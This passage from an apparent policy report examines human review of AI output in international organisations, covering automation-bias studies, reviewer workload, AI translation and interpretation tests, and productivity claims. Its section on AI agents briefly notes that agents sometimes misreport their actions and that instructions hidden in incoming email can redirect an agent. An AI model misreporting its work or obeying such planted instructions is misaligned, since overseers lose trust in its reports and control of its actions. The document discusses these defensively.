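According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers have documented automation bias many times, but its size varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) studied a task much like ordinary office checking. Paid online workers in the United States, 2,784 in all, were shown ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure supposedly extracted by AI, and participants judged whether it was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves to control the errors.

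Participants caught 82 per cent of errors such as swapped digits, and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 per cent of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. An office that plants only typing errors in its tests would therefore greatly overestimate how well its reviewers catch errors.

Beck and colleagues also required half of the participants to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one. These participants accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy did not fall. A small bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI detected errors more reliably than people who liked it. A tool's most enthusiastic users should therefore not be its only reviewers, and rejecting an output should take no more effort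 than approving it.

Online workers have little at stake, which limits how far this experiment's results apply to a secretariat. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. The evidence was much weaker or absent when specialists did tasks that matched their real work. But expertise does not eliminate automation bias. The EDPS cites a study in which 27 radiologists each evaluated 50 mammograms. Their accuracy dropped significantly when the AI's suggestions were wrong, regardless of their experience.

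*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the general public with a sample from the US Military Academy at West Point. Participants made an identification, received AI advice and could then change their answer. When wrong advice contradicted their first answer, the public followed it in 9.0 per cent of cases and the West Point sample in 3.9 per cent. Both rates are fairly low, perhaps partly because participants had to answer before seeing the advice. The experiment did not test whether people notice what an AI leaves out. Omissions are a bigger worry with summaries because the reviewer has no wrong sentence to question.

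The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the experiment most relevant to recruitment, reported in Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues' *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The participants were 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw twelve pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair, knowing the applicants' gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. The applicants were real people who had already done two tasks, adding up numbers and deciding how much borrowed money to return. Recruiters' pay depended on how many sums one of their chosen applicants had got right, and bankers' pay on how much money one of theirs had returned.

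Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 received advice from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told the group using it that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic, discriminatory one. Those who decided without AI favoured women somewhat. The fair AI removed this preference, while the generic AI led professionals to discriminate against women and Italians.

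Yet the professionals did not trust either AI very much. Even when the AI gave one applicant a much better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, barely more often than chance. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. A biased tool can therefore change the overall result even if reviewers often reject its advice, because it pushes all of them in the same direction. This weakens the case for the American rule that an official's independent review can take a hiring tool out of the high-impact category. However, the professionals had only six facts about each applicant, and a recruiter with a full application might be harder to influence.

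In follow-up interviews, 13 of the participants said they needed more guidance on when to override an AI, and they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which summarises the research, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. A recruiter cannot detect a slight bias against Italians in a single choice, but it would show up in a year's totals.

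### How workload can cancel a better model

The speed of review affects what reaches the public. In a hypothetical example with invented figures, an office drafts its reports with AI, and one reviewer spends six hours a day checking them. At 40 pages a day, the reviewer has nine minutes per page and catches 80 per cent of the errors. At 100 pages a day, the reviewer has less than four minutes per page and catches 50 per cent.

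If a draft contains *e* errors per 100 pages and the reviewer catches a share *c* of them, then *e* × (1 − *c*) errors per 100 pages reach publication.

| | Pages a day | Errors per 100 draft pages | Share caught | Errors per 100 published pages | Published errors a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, slow review | 40 | 20 | 80% | 4 | 1.6 |
| New model, slow review | 40 | 10 | 80% | 2 | 0.8 |
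| New model, fast review | 100 | 10 | 50% | 5 | 5 |

The new model makes half as many errors. If the office keeps the workload at 40 pages, the published error rate also halves. If managers raise it to 100 pages because the model is better, the rate rises to 5 errors per 100 pages, which is higher than with the old model. The office then publishes two and a half times as many pages and about three times as many errors a day as it did with the old model.

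If a model makes half as many errors, the reviewer can miss up to twice the share of them before published quality falls below its old level. In this office, the share missed could rise from 20 to 40 per cent without lowering quality, but at 100 pages a day the reviewer misses 50 per cent, so more errors are published than before. Before they set a target, managers can find the highest safe workload by planting errors in the text and measuring how many the reviewer misses at several speeds. The same calculation applies to translators who correct machine translations.

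A better model may also leave errors that are harder to catch. Suppose the old model gets 10 digits wrong and misapplies 10 definitions, and the reviewer catches 82 per cent of the wrong digits and 31 per cent of the misapplied definitions, the rates that Beck and colleagues measured. About 8.7 errors would be published. If the new model makes half as many errors, with 2 wrong digits and 8 misapplied definitions, about 5.9 would be published, which is only about a third fewer.

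An office that cannot lower the workload can at least focus on the riskiest pages. In *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs*, Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026) propose automated checks that send risky or uncertain outputs to a person, while supervisors monitor the system as a whole. They have built this design for medication instructions but have not yet tested it with users.

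In the invented office, suppose 7 of the 10 errors per 100 pages are on the 20 pages that contain statistics or statements attributed to governments. The reviewer spends nine minutes on each of these pages and catches 80 per cent of their errors, then spends just over two minutes on each of the other 80 pages and catches 30 per cent. The review still takes six hours, but about 3.5 errors get through instead of 5. This works only if the office is right about where the errors are, so it should also thoroughly check a few randomly chosen pages from the other 80.

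For decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights, the EDPS recommends that more than one person check the output independently. Two reviewers who each catch 60 per cent of errors would together catch 84 per cent if their misses were independent. In practice, the gain is usually smaller because both tend to miss the same difficult errors, and it may disappear if each assumes that the other has done the checking.

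### The Deloitte report

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, a system that automatically penalises jobseekers. The department published Deloitte's report on 4 July 2025. It contained several errors introduced by the use of AI, including references to works that do not exist, according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*.

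Review failed at both DEWR and Deloitte. An academic who studies welfare noticed the errors and contacted a journalist. DEWR forwarded the journalist's enquiry to Deloitte and asked for an answer the same day. On 3 October DEWR posted a new version with more than a dozen of the errors removed, according to Region, a Canberra news site. Deloitte (2025) apologised to DEWR on 14 October and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". It refunded over A$97,000, about 22 per cent of a contract originally worth about A$440,000, CFO Dive reported.

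Anyone can check whether a reference exists in about a minute, so one person could check 150 in less than three hours. The department also had the authority to send the report back, but most likely nobody there had a strong enough reason to check the references. The department had paid a well-known firm for independent assurance, so its officials could easily assume that the firm had checked its own sources. The academic knew the literature and had no such reason to trust the report.

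As a simple safeguard, a buyer can require consultants to disclose their use of AI and supply a link or copy for every source. An official can then open 20 references at random before the buyer pays. If one reference in ten is false, the official has about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one false reference (1 − 0.9²⁰). Only a reader who knows the subject is likely to notice when a report cites a real study for something the study did not find.

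### When the AI acts

Reviewers can take as long as they need over a draft, because nothing happens until someone approves it. But an AI agent may delete a file or write to a government before anyone reads its report. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current agents also wear down the abilities people need to oversee them.

One cause of ineffective review is approval fatigue, in which agents ask for permission so often that users stop paying attention to what they approve. Agents also produce plans, intermediate results and messages faster than anyone can read them. People who no longer do the work lose the skill to judge it, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers train models on human feedback, so careless approvals could make later models worse.

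Much of the position paper's evidence comes from software developers and older kinds of automation, not from officials. Developers who oversee coding agents tend to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and to assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Officials in a secretariat could easily pick up similar habits, such as trusting an agent's neat list of completed tasks.

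Organisations can reduce approval fatigue by asking for approval only before irreversible steps. If the agent that manages the shared mailbox for delegations takes 200 steps a day, an official who spends 15 seconds approving each one uses 50 minutes and examines nothing properly. If only five steps are irreversible, such as sending a reply to a delegation, the official can spend ten minutes on each in the same time. The approval screen should display the actual email, its recipients and attachments, and the message it answers. A description written by the agent is not enough, because agents sometimes give misleading accounts of their actions.

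The organisation can also make some steps easier to undo, for example by holding outgoing messages for an hour or having the software archive files when the agent deletes them. Payments, publication and changes to access rights would still need approval in advance.

Limited permissions protect the organisation when approval fails. The mailbox agent should have its own account, which can read that mailbox and save drafts but cannot send messages, delete anything or open other folders. If it used the official's account, it could open everything the official can. Written instructions to the agent are a much weaker control, because an outsider can hide contrary instructions in an incoming email. An agent that can both read confidential files and send messages outside the organisation is especially risky, so it is best not to give one agent both permissions.

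Logs let people reconstruct what happened. The surrounding software should record every file the agent opens, every tool it uses and every message it prepares, along with who approved each step and what they saw. Since nobody will read all of this, reviewers need to work from a sample. The EDPS suggests analysing a fixed share of decision logs, such as 10 per cent, covering different kinds of outcomes. Ten per cent would be about 20 steps a day for the mailbox agent. Staff also need the log when they stop an agent partway through a job, for example to see which 60 of 120 invitations it has already sent.

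Mitchell and colleagues also recommend deliberate pauses at important points, rotation of overseers, training to recognise fatigue, and measures to preserve people's skills. To preserve skills, for example, a team could run the mailbox by hand one day a month, which would also prepare the team for the loss of a supplier.

### Review as an excuse for poor tools

Critics argue that mandatory review can do harm by making a poor tool look acceptable. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examined the entry in a public algorithm register for Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for benefits. According to the entry, Avola makes no decisions automatically and caseworkers have the final say. The study calls this a "comforting but shaky reassurance", because it can keep citizens who read it from seeing bias, opacity and pressure on caseworkers.

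An organisation may approve a doubtful tool on condition that a person reviews its output. If the reviewer has too little time or authority to catch the errors, the condition is still formally met and the tool stays in use. The EDPS warns that organisations may also test a system less thoroughly because they expect people to catch its mistakes. When an error does harm, the reviewer who signed off on the output may take the blame. Verfassungsblog (2025), a constitutional law blog, asks whether the mere presence of a human provides accountability or is largely symbolic.

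Regulators reply that review was never meant to make up for a bad system. Article 14 presents oversight as a way to address the risks that remain after a supplier has met the Act's other requirements. The Global Privacy Assembly (2025), a forum of data protection authorities, resolved that oversight is not an adequate remedy for a fundamentally flawed system, and that organisations must first determine whether AI is appropriate. The EDPS goes further and advises against putting a system into production if it needs frequent human intervention to work correctly. This advice is sound, but an understaffed organisation will be tempted to conclude that the intervention its system needs is not frequent.

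Abolishing review would be worse than keeping it, since the social worker in *Fault Lines* did prevent a mistake. But this does not answer critics who want organisations to prove that review works before relying on it. Their demand is reasonable, and organisations can meet it fairly easily by planting errors and checking whether reviewers catch them.

An organisation should decide whether to approve a tool based on the errors that remain after review, measured with the reviewers and workload it will actually have. If a hypothetical tool for screening applicants wrongly recommends rejecting 20 qualified people per vacancy, and tests show that recruiters catch 30 per cent of these mistakes, 14 qualified people will still be rejected. Before approving the tool, the risk owner should compare that figure with the number of qualified people recruiters wrongly reject without it.

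## Translation and interpretation

Translation deals with written texts and interpretation with speech. Secretariats have gone further in using AI for this work than for most other tasks. Mistakes can have diplomatic consequences, because a delegation may read a mistranslated word as a change of position. Translators had strict procedures for checking texts long before they had AI, so if human review fails here, it is unlikely to succeed in offices without that tradition.

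### From draft to published document

UN documents range from one-page diplomatic notes to reports of 60,000 words. An editor first makes sure that the original is clear, coherent and factually accurate. The translator then opens it in eLUNa, the UN's own translation software. The United Nations' *Translation* page explains that such tools draw on databases of earlier translations and on UNTERM, the official terminology database. Many documents belong to a series, and when this year's report repeats a paragraph from last year's, the software can offer its official translation.

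A machine translation system can supply a draft of new passages. The translator then corrects this draft, a task called post-editing. A reviser, usually a more experienced linguist, may compare the result with the original before the document is formatted and published. In self-revision, translators check their own work and no colleague compares it with the original.

The translator decides whether to accept what the software offers. Suppose last year's resolution "welcomes" a report and this year's only "takes note of" it. The rest of the paragraph is identical, so the software presents last year's translation as a close match. Delegates may have spent two days negotiating the new verb, and a translator in a hurry could easily leave the old one in place.

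A second linguist might catch such a slip, but revision has become much rarer. United Nations (2025) conference statistics show that revisers in New York, Geneva, Vienna and Nairobi checked 59.4 million words of in-house translation in 2019 but only 24.5 million in 2024, a fall of 59 per cent. The volume of translation fell by only 9 per cent. More than half of the drop in revision came in 2020, before ChatGPT was released, so generative AI cannot be the main cause. A shift towards self-revision is a more likely explanation.

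Deen reported that a UN spokesperson said translation always has a human in the loop. This is probably true of official documents, but one person now does much of the checking that two used to share.

### Ambiguity that delegations negotiated

Delegations sometimes agree on a sentence only because each can read it differently. The United Nations describes some diplomatic wording as "deliberately obscure or ambiguous". A translation that removes this ambiguity is inaccurate.

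The best-known example is Security Council resolution 242, adopted in November 1967 after the Six-Day War. The English text calls for the withdrawal of Israeli armed forces "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". Because there is no "the" before "territories", Israel and others have argued that the text does not require withdrawal from all of them. The French text has "des territoires occupés", which a French reader would normally take to mean "from *the* occupied territories". That supports the Arab states' view that Israel had to leave all of them.

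The French translator could have written "de territoires occupés", which is vaguer but less natural. The Russian translator did not face this choice, because Russian has no articles. Supporters of the narrower reading point out that the Council negotiated the text in English. Supporters of the broader one cite the preamble, which stresses that states may not acquire territory by war. The argument has lasted nearly sixty years and still involves the difference between the two versions.

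Machine translation makes this kind of problem harder to notice. A model tends to produce the most natural French, which would usually include the article. The post-editor sees a correct, fluent sentence with no sign that the English was ambiguous. A translator who starts from the original has to choose an article and is more likely to think about the choice.

A later report that quotes resolution 242 in French must use the official French text, even though it doesn't match the English perfectly. A database of earlier translations will retrieve that text, but a language model that translates the quotation afresh might change the wording to match the English and so make the report appear to take a side.

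AI could still help with ambiguity. Before publication, a translator could ask a model to list every reading that the English and French versions allow, and compare the lists. The lists would not show which ambiguities the delegations intended, so the committee's secretary should tell the translators which phrases to leave ambiguous. This process takes a few minutes for a short resolution but would be impractical for a 60,000-word report, which rarely needs it.

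High average accuracy is a poor measure of a diplomatic translation, because a meeting may focus on the few passages that are wrong. UN Today's *Translation and multilingualism* describes members of expert bodies who search reports thousands of words long for very specific information, which may be in just one or two ambiguous sentences. An inconsistency between language versions can bring the debate to "a juddering halt".

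### Rules for different readers

WHO's rules for translation depend mainly on the audience. Staff may use an AI tool covered by an enterprise agreement to translate intranet pages, internal training materials and internal emails. Text translated by AI alone should carry a disclaimer. WHO's translators must review and approve translations of official communications, publications and documents for its governing bodies.

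At least, that is evidently the intention. The entry (UC015) forbids using tools "not under an Enterprise Agreement" without the translators' review, and gives governing body documents as an example. Read literally, it doesn't cover someone who translates such a document with an approved tool and skips the review. WHO should make these separate conditions, since the agreement is there to protect the data and the review to make sure the meaning is right.

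A proposed guide by ITU (2023) bases the choice between human and machine translation on the type of text as well as the audience. It keeps human translation for content that is statutory, legally binding or highly technical, such as the Radio Regulations, the treaty under which states share radio frequencies. It recommends machine translation for news stories, blogs and press releases, where readers may accept a "good enough" version, and for specialised publications with too few readers to justify the cost of a translator.

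| Text | WHO | ITU's proposed guide |
|---|---|---|
| Internal emails and training materials | AI with a disclaimer | Not a main concern of the guide |
| Press releases | Translators' review, if they count as official communications | Machine translation |
| Documents for governing bodies | Translators' review | Human translation, with a machine version for delegates in the meantime |
| Legally binding texts | Translators' review | Human translation |

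Post-editing comes between the two methods. ITU distinguishes light from intensive post-editing, and notes that either saves less time and money than publishing the raw output. This matters because estimates of AI's savings in translation often start from the seconds it takes to produce a draft.

ITU also lets delegates create a machine translation of a meeting document when the human translation is not ready. The machine translation must carry a disclaimer or watermark, and the original, usually in English, remains the reference version. A delegate who works in Arabic can then read a proposal on the evening it arrives. But a delegate who relies on a mistranslated clause is responsible for doing so under ITU's disclaimer, a risk that a colleague who reads English does not take. The arrangement is fair as a stopgap, but it would become unequal treatment if ITU stopped providing the human translations.

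### Why nobody can check interpretation in advance

Delegates hear simultaneous interpretation while the speaker is still talking. If a reviewer checked each sentence first, the delay would grow, and after a few sentences delegates listening in French would be reacting to a point the meeting had already finished discussing. A supervisor can stop a faulty AI system, but delegates will already have heard any errors it made before then.

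Human interpreters also work without anyone checking their words first, but they notice many of their own mistakes and correct them aloud. They also know how to avoid errors when they miss a detail. For example, an interpreter who doesn't catch a president's name can say "the President".

WHO applies different rules to speech. For meetings of its own workforce, it allows AI interpretation under an enterprise agreement, with a disclaimer that the host can announce, post in the chat or include in the agenda. For meetings with outsiders, WHO (2026) bars any tool that its language group has not tested and approved. It also asks for "supervision and editing", although it notes in the same entry that simultaneous interpretation prevents human review. Supervision could mean that someone who knows both languages listens and can interrupt, but editing can only improve the transcript afterwards.

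WHO's interpreters had tested such a tool the year before, because technical departments with little money were asking for AI interpretation. WHO's *Report on WORDLY AI Interpretation* (2025) describes the test. The interpreters chose Wordly, a commercial product which outside consultants had rated as the leading provider. They selected 18 speeches from the 2024 World Health Assembly, three in each official language, and had the system interpret each into the other five, producing 90 interpretations.

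Wordly turns speech into text, translates the text and reads the translation aloud, so a transcription mistake carries through to the translation and the audio. Staff from WHO's language services, helped by one current and one former teacher of interpretation from the University of Geneva, divided each speech into segments of one or two sentences. They gave each segment 1 for good, 0.5 for poor or 0 for unacceptable. The pass mark was 75 per cent. They graded the content, and considered style and delivery only where these affected the meaning.

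One interpretation out of 90, from English into French, passed on content. The average score was 46 per cent. The graders also looked for errors that could embarrass WHO, a speaker or a country, or cause a diplomatic incident, and a single such error disqualified an interpretation. Every interpretation had at least one, including the one that passed on content, and some had as many as nine.

The examples are more informative than the scores:

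- "Brunei Darussalam" in a Chinese speech became "the brunette Russel" in Arabic.
- A French speaker's hepatitis became Ebola in Arabic.
- An Arabic speaker said that maternal mortality had fallen *by* about 70 per cent. In French and Russian it had fallen *to* about 70 per cent, which would leave more than twice as many deaths.
- Spain's delegate referred to terrorist attacks by Hamas. The Arabic audio replaced "Hamas" with a meaningless word, and the AI transcript replaced it with the United States.

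A reviewer would probably have caught the last error within seconds in a written text, but in a meeting the American delegation might have asked for the floor before anyone identified the mistake.

Wordly also sometimes fell more than 32 seconds behind the speaker, while human interpreters usually stay within five seconds. As a result, it did not always interpret the last sentences of a speech, where delegates often make their requests.

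These results call for caution. The graders work in the profession that the product might replace, and they knew they were grading a machine. They chose difficult speeches, half of them very fast, and did not score human interpreters on the same material. Some graders did not know both languages and relied on an English translation. Most importantly, the test is from June 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since then. But the recordings are public, and errors such as confusing Ebola with hepatitis are obvious without a grading scale. The test justified WHO's caution in 2025, but it does not show how a current system would perform.

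WHO concluded that AI interpretation was unfit for meetings with outsiders, and recommended that staff who understood the languages attend any internal meeting that used it. The 2026 entry now also allows AI interpretation at meetings with outsiders if the tool passes WHO's tests. This change is sensible provided that WHO keeps the rule that one serious error disqualifies an interpretation, and also applies it to human interpreters to find out whether the standard is achievable.

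### Six equal languages, unequal machines

AI does not handle the UN's official languages equally well, although they have equal status. In WHO's test, interpretation into English scored 51 per cent on average and into Chinese 40 per cent. Interpretation from English averaged 54 per cent and from French 36 per cent. The test used only three speeches per language, so these averages depend heavily on which speeches were chosen, and WHO thinks the French ones were unusually hard. Despite English's advantage in the scores, interpretations into English contained the most reputational risks, 46 in total.

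The closest evidence on written translation comes from outside the UN. In the proceedings of the *Conference of the European Association for Machine Translation*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) tested 15 language models on 22 language pairs. Pairs that did not include English consistently scored lower on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. This matters when a government submits a document in Russian and a colleague needs it in Arabic. But COMET scores are hard to compare between languages, and a lower score does not show whether the model chose a clumsy phrase or reversed the meaning of a commitment.

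The United Nations reports that 403 of 451 responses to its 2024 global survey, or 89 per cent, rated translated documents as good or very good. The published results are broken down by duty station, not by language or by whether the translator started from a machine draft, so they cannot be used to compare quality with and without machine drafts. Delegates can also judge whether a text reads well much more easily than whether it matches the original, so a fluent mistranslation would probably receive a good rating.

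On 4 September 2026, the General Assembly adopted a resolution on multilingualism by consensus. In the United Nations' *General Assembly* meeting transcript, Andorra's representative, who helped lead the negotiations, says the text stresses the equality of the six official languages. It also encourages the Secretary-General to use machine translation and AI drafting tools under appropriate human oversight and quality control. The negotiators cut the text from 92 paragraphs to 41, and the Secretariat confirmed in writing that the resolution would cost nothing extra.

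The Assembly also expressed deep concern about savings that affect interpretation, translation and documents, according to OIF's *Multilinguisme aux Nations Unies*. OIF, the organisation of French-speaking countries, campaigns for the use of French and took part in the lobbying, but its account matches Andorra's.

The resolution doesn't settle what equality requires. It could mean that all language versions appear at the same time, which machine translation makes much easier, or that they are all equally reliable, which machine translation may make harder. An organisation that publishes six versions on the same morning, two of them noticeably worse, meets only the first standard. With no extra money, secretariats will be tempted to choose that standard, because a missing translation is much easier to notice than a poor one.

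### What translators must produce in a day

For decades the UN expected its translators to complete five pages a day. On 31 December 2020 the General Assembly raised this productivity standard to 5.8 pages. It justified the change by saying that new methods and technologies had already made higher output possible, and noted that the old standard dated from before computers.

The department that runs the UN's conferences applied the new figure from 1 May 2021. It also raised the standard for self-revision, which the Assembly had not mentioned, by the same proportion, from 5.5 pages to 6.4. Translators challenged this before the UN Dispute Tribunal in *Ovcharenko et al. Kutner et al. v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2023).

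The translators argued that the Assembly had set a figure to estimate, for budgeting, how many staff a translation service needs, and that the department had turned it into a personal target that affected their performance ratings and contracts. They also said that the department as a whole already averaged 5.8 pages, so the Assembly was only recognising existing output. In staff surveys they submitted, 74 per cent of respondents in 2021 and 71 per cent in 2022 reported working longer hours or weekends.

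Management replied that a working group had studied the history of the standards, discussed the change with staff and proposed training and other help for the transition. The UN Dispute Tribunal rejected all the claims in January 2023. An excerpt of the judgment confirms that it found the head of the department had the discretion to adjust the self-revision standard proportionally. The tribunal decides whether a decision was lawful and rational, not whether it was the best one, so its ruling does not establish that a translator can properly check 6.4 pages of their own work in a day.

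The UN does measure output. These are the average numbers of words each translator processed per working day, from the United Nations:

| Duty station | 2020 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 2,182 | 2,125 | 2,253 |
| Geneva | 1,914 | 2,166 | 2,527 |
| Vienna | 2,211 | 2,108 | 2,702 |
| Nairobi | 1,814 | 2,215 | 2,339 |

At the UN's usual count of 330 words per page, 5.8 pages is 1,914 words. Three of the four duty stations had already reached that in 2020, which supports the translators' argument about existing output. Between 2020 and 2023, when the higher standard took effect, output rose in Geneva and Nairobi but fell slightly in New York and Vienna.

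All four figures rose in 2024, but AI may not be the reason. The UN left the English translation service out of the calculation that year, so part of the rise may come from the change in method. The measure of words per working day also doesn't account for overtime, so pages finished at the weekend would appear as higher productivity.

The UN has measured how many words its translators process, how many words revisers check and how satisfied its readers are. It has only assumed that technology explains the gains, that quality has held up with less than half as much revision, and that all six languages benefit equally. The United Nations' *Draft report* (2017) records a delegation asking what the productivity figures meant and requesting revision data for all four duty stations. The UN now publishes that data, but an error rate would be more useful.

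The assumption about languages matters most to individual translators. In a working day of seven and a half hours, a standard of five pages allows 90 minutes per page, and a standard of 5.8 pages allows about 78. Suppose that post-editing takes 65 minutes per page in one language, where the machine drafts are good, and 85 minutes in another, where they are worse. A translator working in the first language finishes 5.8 pages in 6.3 hours and has time to check them again. A translator working in the second needs 8.2 hours, and will either work late or check less. A single standard would leave less time for review in the language with the worse drafts.

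Abdellaoui, a reviser in Geneva and staff representative, makes the same objection to uniform standards and asks whether anyone has counted the time translators spend finding and fixing AI errors. Management could answer by timing translators in each language on comparable documents, with and without machine drafts. Revisers could then count the errors without knowing which translations had started as machine drafts. Until this is done, separate standards for each language would be fairer than a single one, although managers would have to explain to delegations why languages of equal status have different targets.

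### The 2026 framework for language services

The Chief Executives Board recently endorsed a separate model policy framework for AI in language services. According to Abdellaoui, it is non-binding guidance, like the general framework of 2024. It encourages organisations to consult their staff and acknowledges the risk of "de-professionalization of the workforce".

Abdellaoui, who is a party to the dispute, objects that the framework has no guarantees on staffing or workload, no protection against standards based on assumed gains, and no binding role for staff representatives. The Board could reply that it has no power to set the agencies' staffing levels. That is a good reason not to specify how many posts there should be, but a weaker one for leaving out a principle that every agency could apply to its own figures, such as raising a standard only after measuring the gains in each language.

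De-professionalisation also affects quality. Translators learn to recognise wording that negotiators left ambiguous on purpose by drafting sentences and having a reviser explain their mistakes. If new recruits mostly approve machine drafts, and revisers see less than half as many words as in 2019, few will learn the skill this way. An organisation that adopts the framework could reserve some politically sensitive texts for unaided translation with full revision, partly as training.

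It should also give translators a clear right to reject a machine draft and start again, because some drafts take longer to repair than to replace. A translator with a page target may repair such a draft anyway, because starting again would feel like wasting the time already spent.

### The EU's translation services

The EU has 24 official languages and therefore 552 possible directions of translation (24 × 23), compared with 30 at the UN. All language versions of an EU law are equally authentic, and the Court of Justice compares them when they conflict. This gives EU translators a safeguard that the UN mostly lacks, since no court routinely settles what a Security Council resolution means.

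The European Commission's translation department had 1,944 staff in 2024, about 70 per cent of them translators, revisers, terminologists and other language specialists. Its machine translation service, eTranslation, produced 763.5 million pages that year, according to the Commission's *Translating for Europe* (2025). If the roughly 1,360 specialists had only checked machine output, at 20 pages each a day for 220 days, they would have covered about 6 million pages, less than 1 per cent of that output.

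Most of the Commission's raw machine translations are not reviewed and don't need to be. The Commission offers them to give readers the general idea of a document and to give its translators a starting point. An official who wants to know whether a Finnish letter is about fisheries can tolerate errors that would be unacceptable in a regulation. Limiting raw translations to these uses is a clearer safeguard than a general promise to keep a human in the loop, but it works only if readers remember the limit when they forward a rough translation to someone else.

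The Commission is also building its own tools, and in July 2026 its translators presented work on a large language model that covers all 24 official EU languages, according to the European Commission's *International cooperation in language services* (2026). A public model could serve smaller languages such as Maltese, which offer commercial developers few customers, and would reduce dependence on outside suppliers. The UN would similarly benefit from good translation between Arabic, Chinese and Russian that doesn't go through English, and its archive of official documents in six languages would be well suited to training a model.

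The Translation Centre for the Bodies of the European Union (2026), which works for the EU's agencies, calls human expertise "indispensable" in its plans for 2027–2029 but expects AI to keep reshaping its work. Slator's *Post-Editing Machine Translation according to the European Union* reports that a €2.8 million call for tenders from the Centre covered both translation and post-editing and stated how many pages freelancers should produce per day. The Centre thus treats post-editing as a separate service, whereas the UN's figure of 5.8 pages applies whether or not the translator started from a machine draft. Because the Centre's documents are confidential, only translators named in the contract may work on them, and they must connect to the Centre's own IT system.

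The EU and UN services already exchange information at a yearly meeting of more than 80 international organisations, which set up a Task Force on Language Technologies in 2026. The task force could begin by repeating WHO's test. The 18 speeches are public and last about 50 minutes in total, so running them through a new tool would take an afternoon, although grading the 90 results would take much longer. If human interpreters also interpreted the speeches, and the graders did not know which versions were human, organisations would have a fair comparison of human and AI interpretation in all six languages.

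## Measuring results, auditing and stopping a tool

A fair test of an AI tool compares work done with it to similar work done without it. Few public bodies have run one. Most have asked staff how much time they think the tool saves them. Asking is quick and cheap, but the answers are weak evidence for renewing a contract.

### What a fair test needs

Suppose a department wants to know whether an AI assistant helps officials write briefing notes. Before anyone receives the tool, the department should record how many notes officials finish, how long each takes from request to clearance, and how many errors reviewers find. Without this baseline, it will have to rely on people's memories of how long the work used to take.

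Measuring a tool's results also requires a comparison group, because output changes for many reasons besides the tool. If 200 officials want the tool and there are 100 licences, the department can draw lots and give the others their licences three months later. Drawing lots is fairer than choosing volunteers, and it prevents the most enthusiastic staff from all ending up in the group with AI.

In an invented example, officials with the tool go from 4.0 notes a week to 4.8. Those on the waiting list go from 4.0 to 4.5, because a conference is approaching and everyone is writing more. The tool's effect is the difference between the two changes:

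(4.8 − 4.0) − (4.5 − 4.0) = 0.3 notes a week

A department that looked only at the officials with AI would have credited the tool with 0.8.

Departments should measure the time taken until a note is ready to use. If the author spends 20 minutes less on a draft but the supervisor spends 25 minutes more, the department has lost five minutes, although the author will sincerely report a saving. Someone who does not know which notes involved AI should also grade a sample, because producing notes faster is no gain if they are worse.

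### Minutes that staff report

The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports the best-known figure, an average saving of 26 minutes a day. It describes a British trial with 20,000 staff in 12 government organisations from 30 September to 31 December 2024. Near the end, users chose a range for the time Copilot saved them each day, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. The service calculated the average from the midpoint of each range, counting the top one as 60 minutes.

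Over a year that is about 13 working days. The UK government's press release *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks* called it "nearly 2 working weeks", although 13 working days is more than two and a half working weeks.

The trial had no comparison group, and only 7,115 users answered the survey. They were probably keener on Copilot than the rest, since 2 per cent of them had not used it at all, while about a fifth of licence holders were inactive in a typical month. If those who did not answer saved half as much time as those who did, the average saving for all 20,000 would be under 18 minutes. The Government Digital Service advises reading its figure alongside research on what such savings are worth.

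Britain's Department for Work and Pensions surveyed 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 non-users of similar grades and business areas. DWP (2026) compared the two groups and estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day on routine tasks. The licences had gone to volunteers and people their colleagues nominated, and nobody had measured their work before they got Copilot.

The estimate depends heavily on one adjustment. The raw difference between the groups was 10 minutes, and 11 after DWP allowed for grade, age, job and several other characteristics. It rose to 19 when DWP added people's interest in AI. DWP explains this by suggesting that enthusiasts would spend longer on these tasks without Copilot, perhaps because they polish their emails more. That may be true, but DWP measured this interest after months of use, and Copilot may have increased it. If so, adjusting for it can distort the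 result, so it is safer to treat the estimate as a range from 10 to 19 minutes.

It is also doubtful whether the 19 minutes is a daily total. DWP gives savings of 26 minutes for searching, 25 for writing emails and 24 for summarising, so 19 looks like an average for each of the eight tasks in the survey. Eight tasks at 19 minutes would come to 152 minutes, a third of the working day, which is hard to believe when only 30 per cent of users said that Copilot saved them more than an hour. Whether the figure is a daily total or an average per task, its closeness to the cross-government 26 minutes does not show that the two trials roughly agree.

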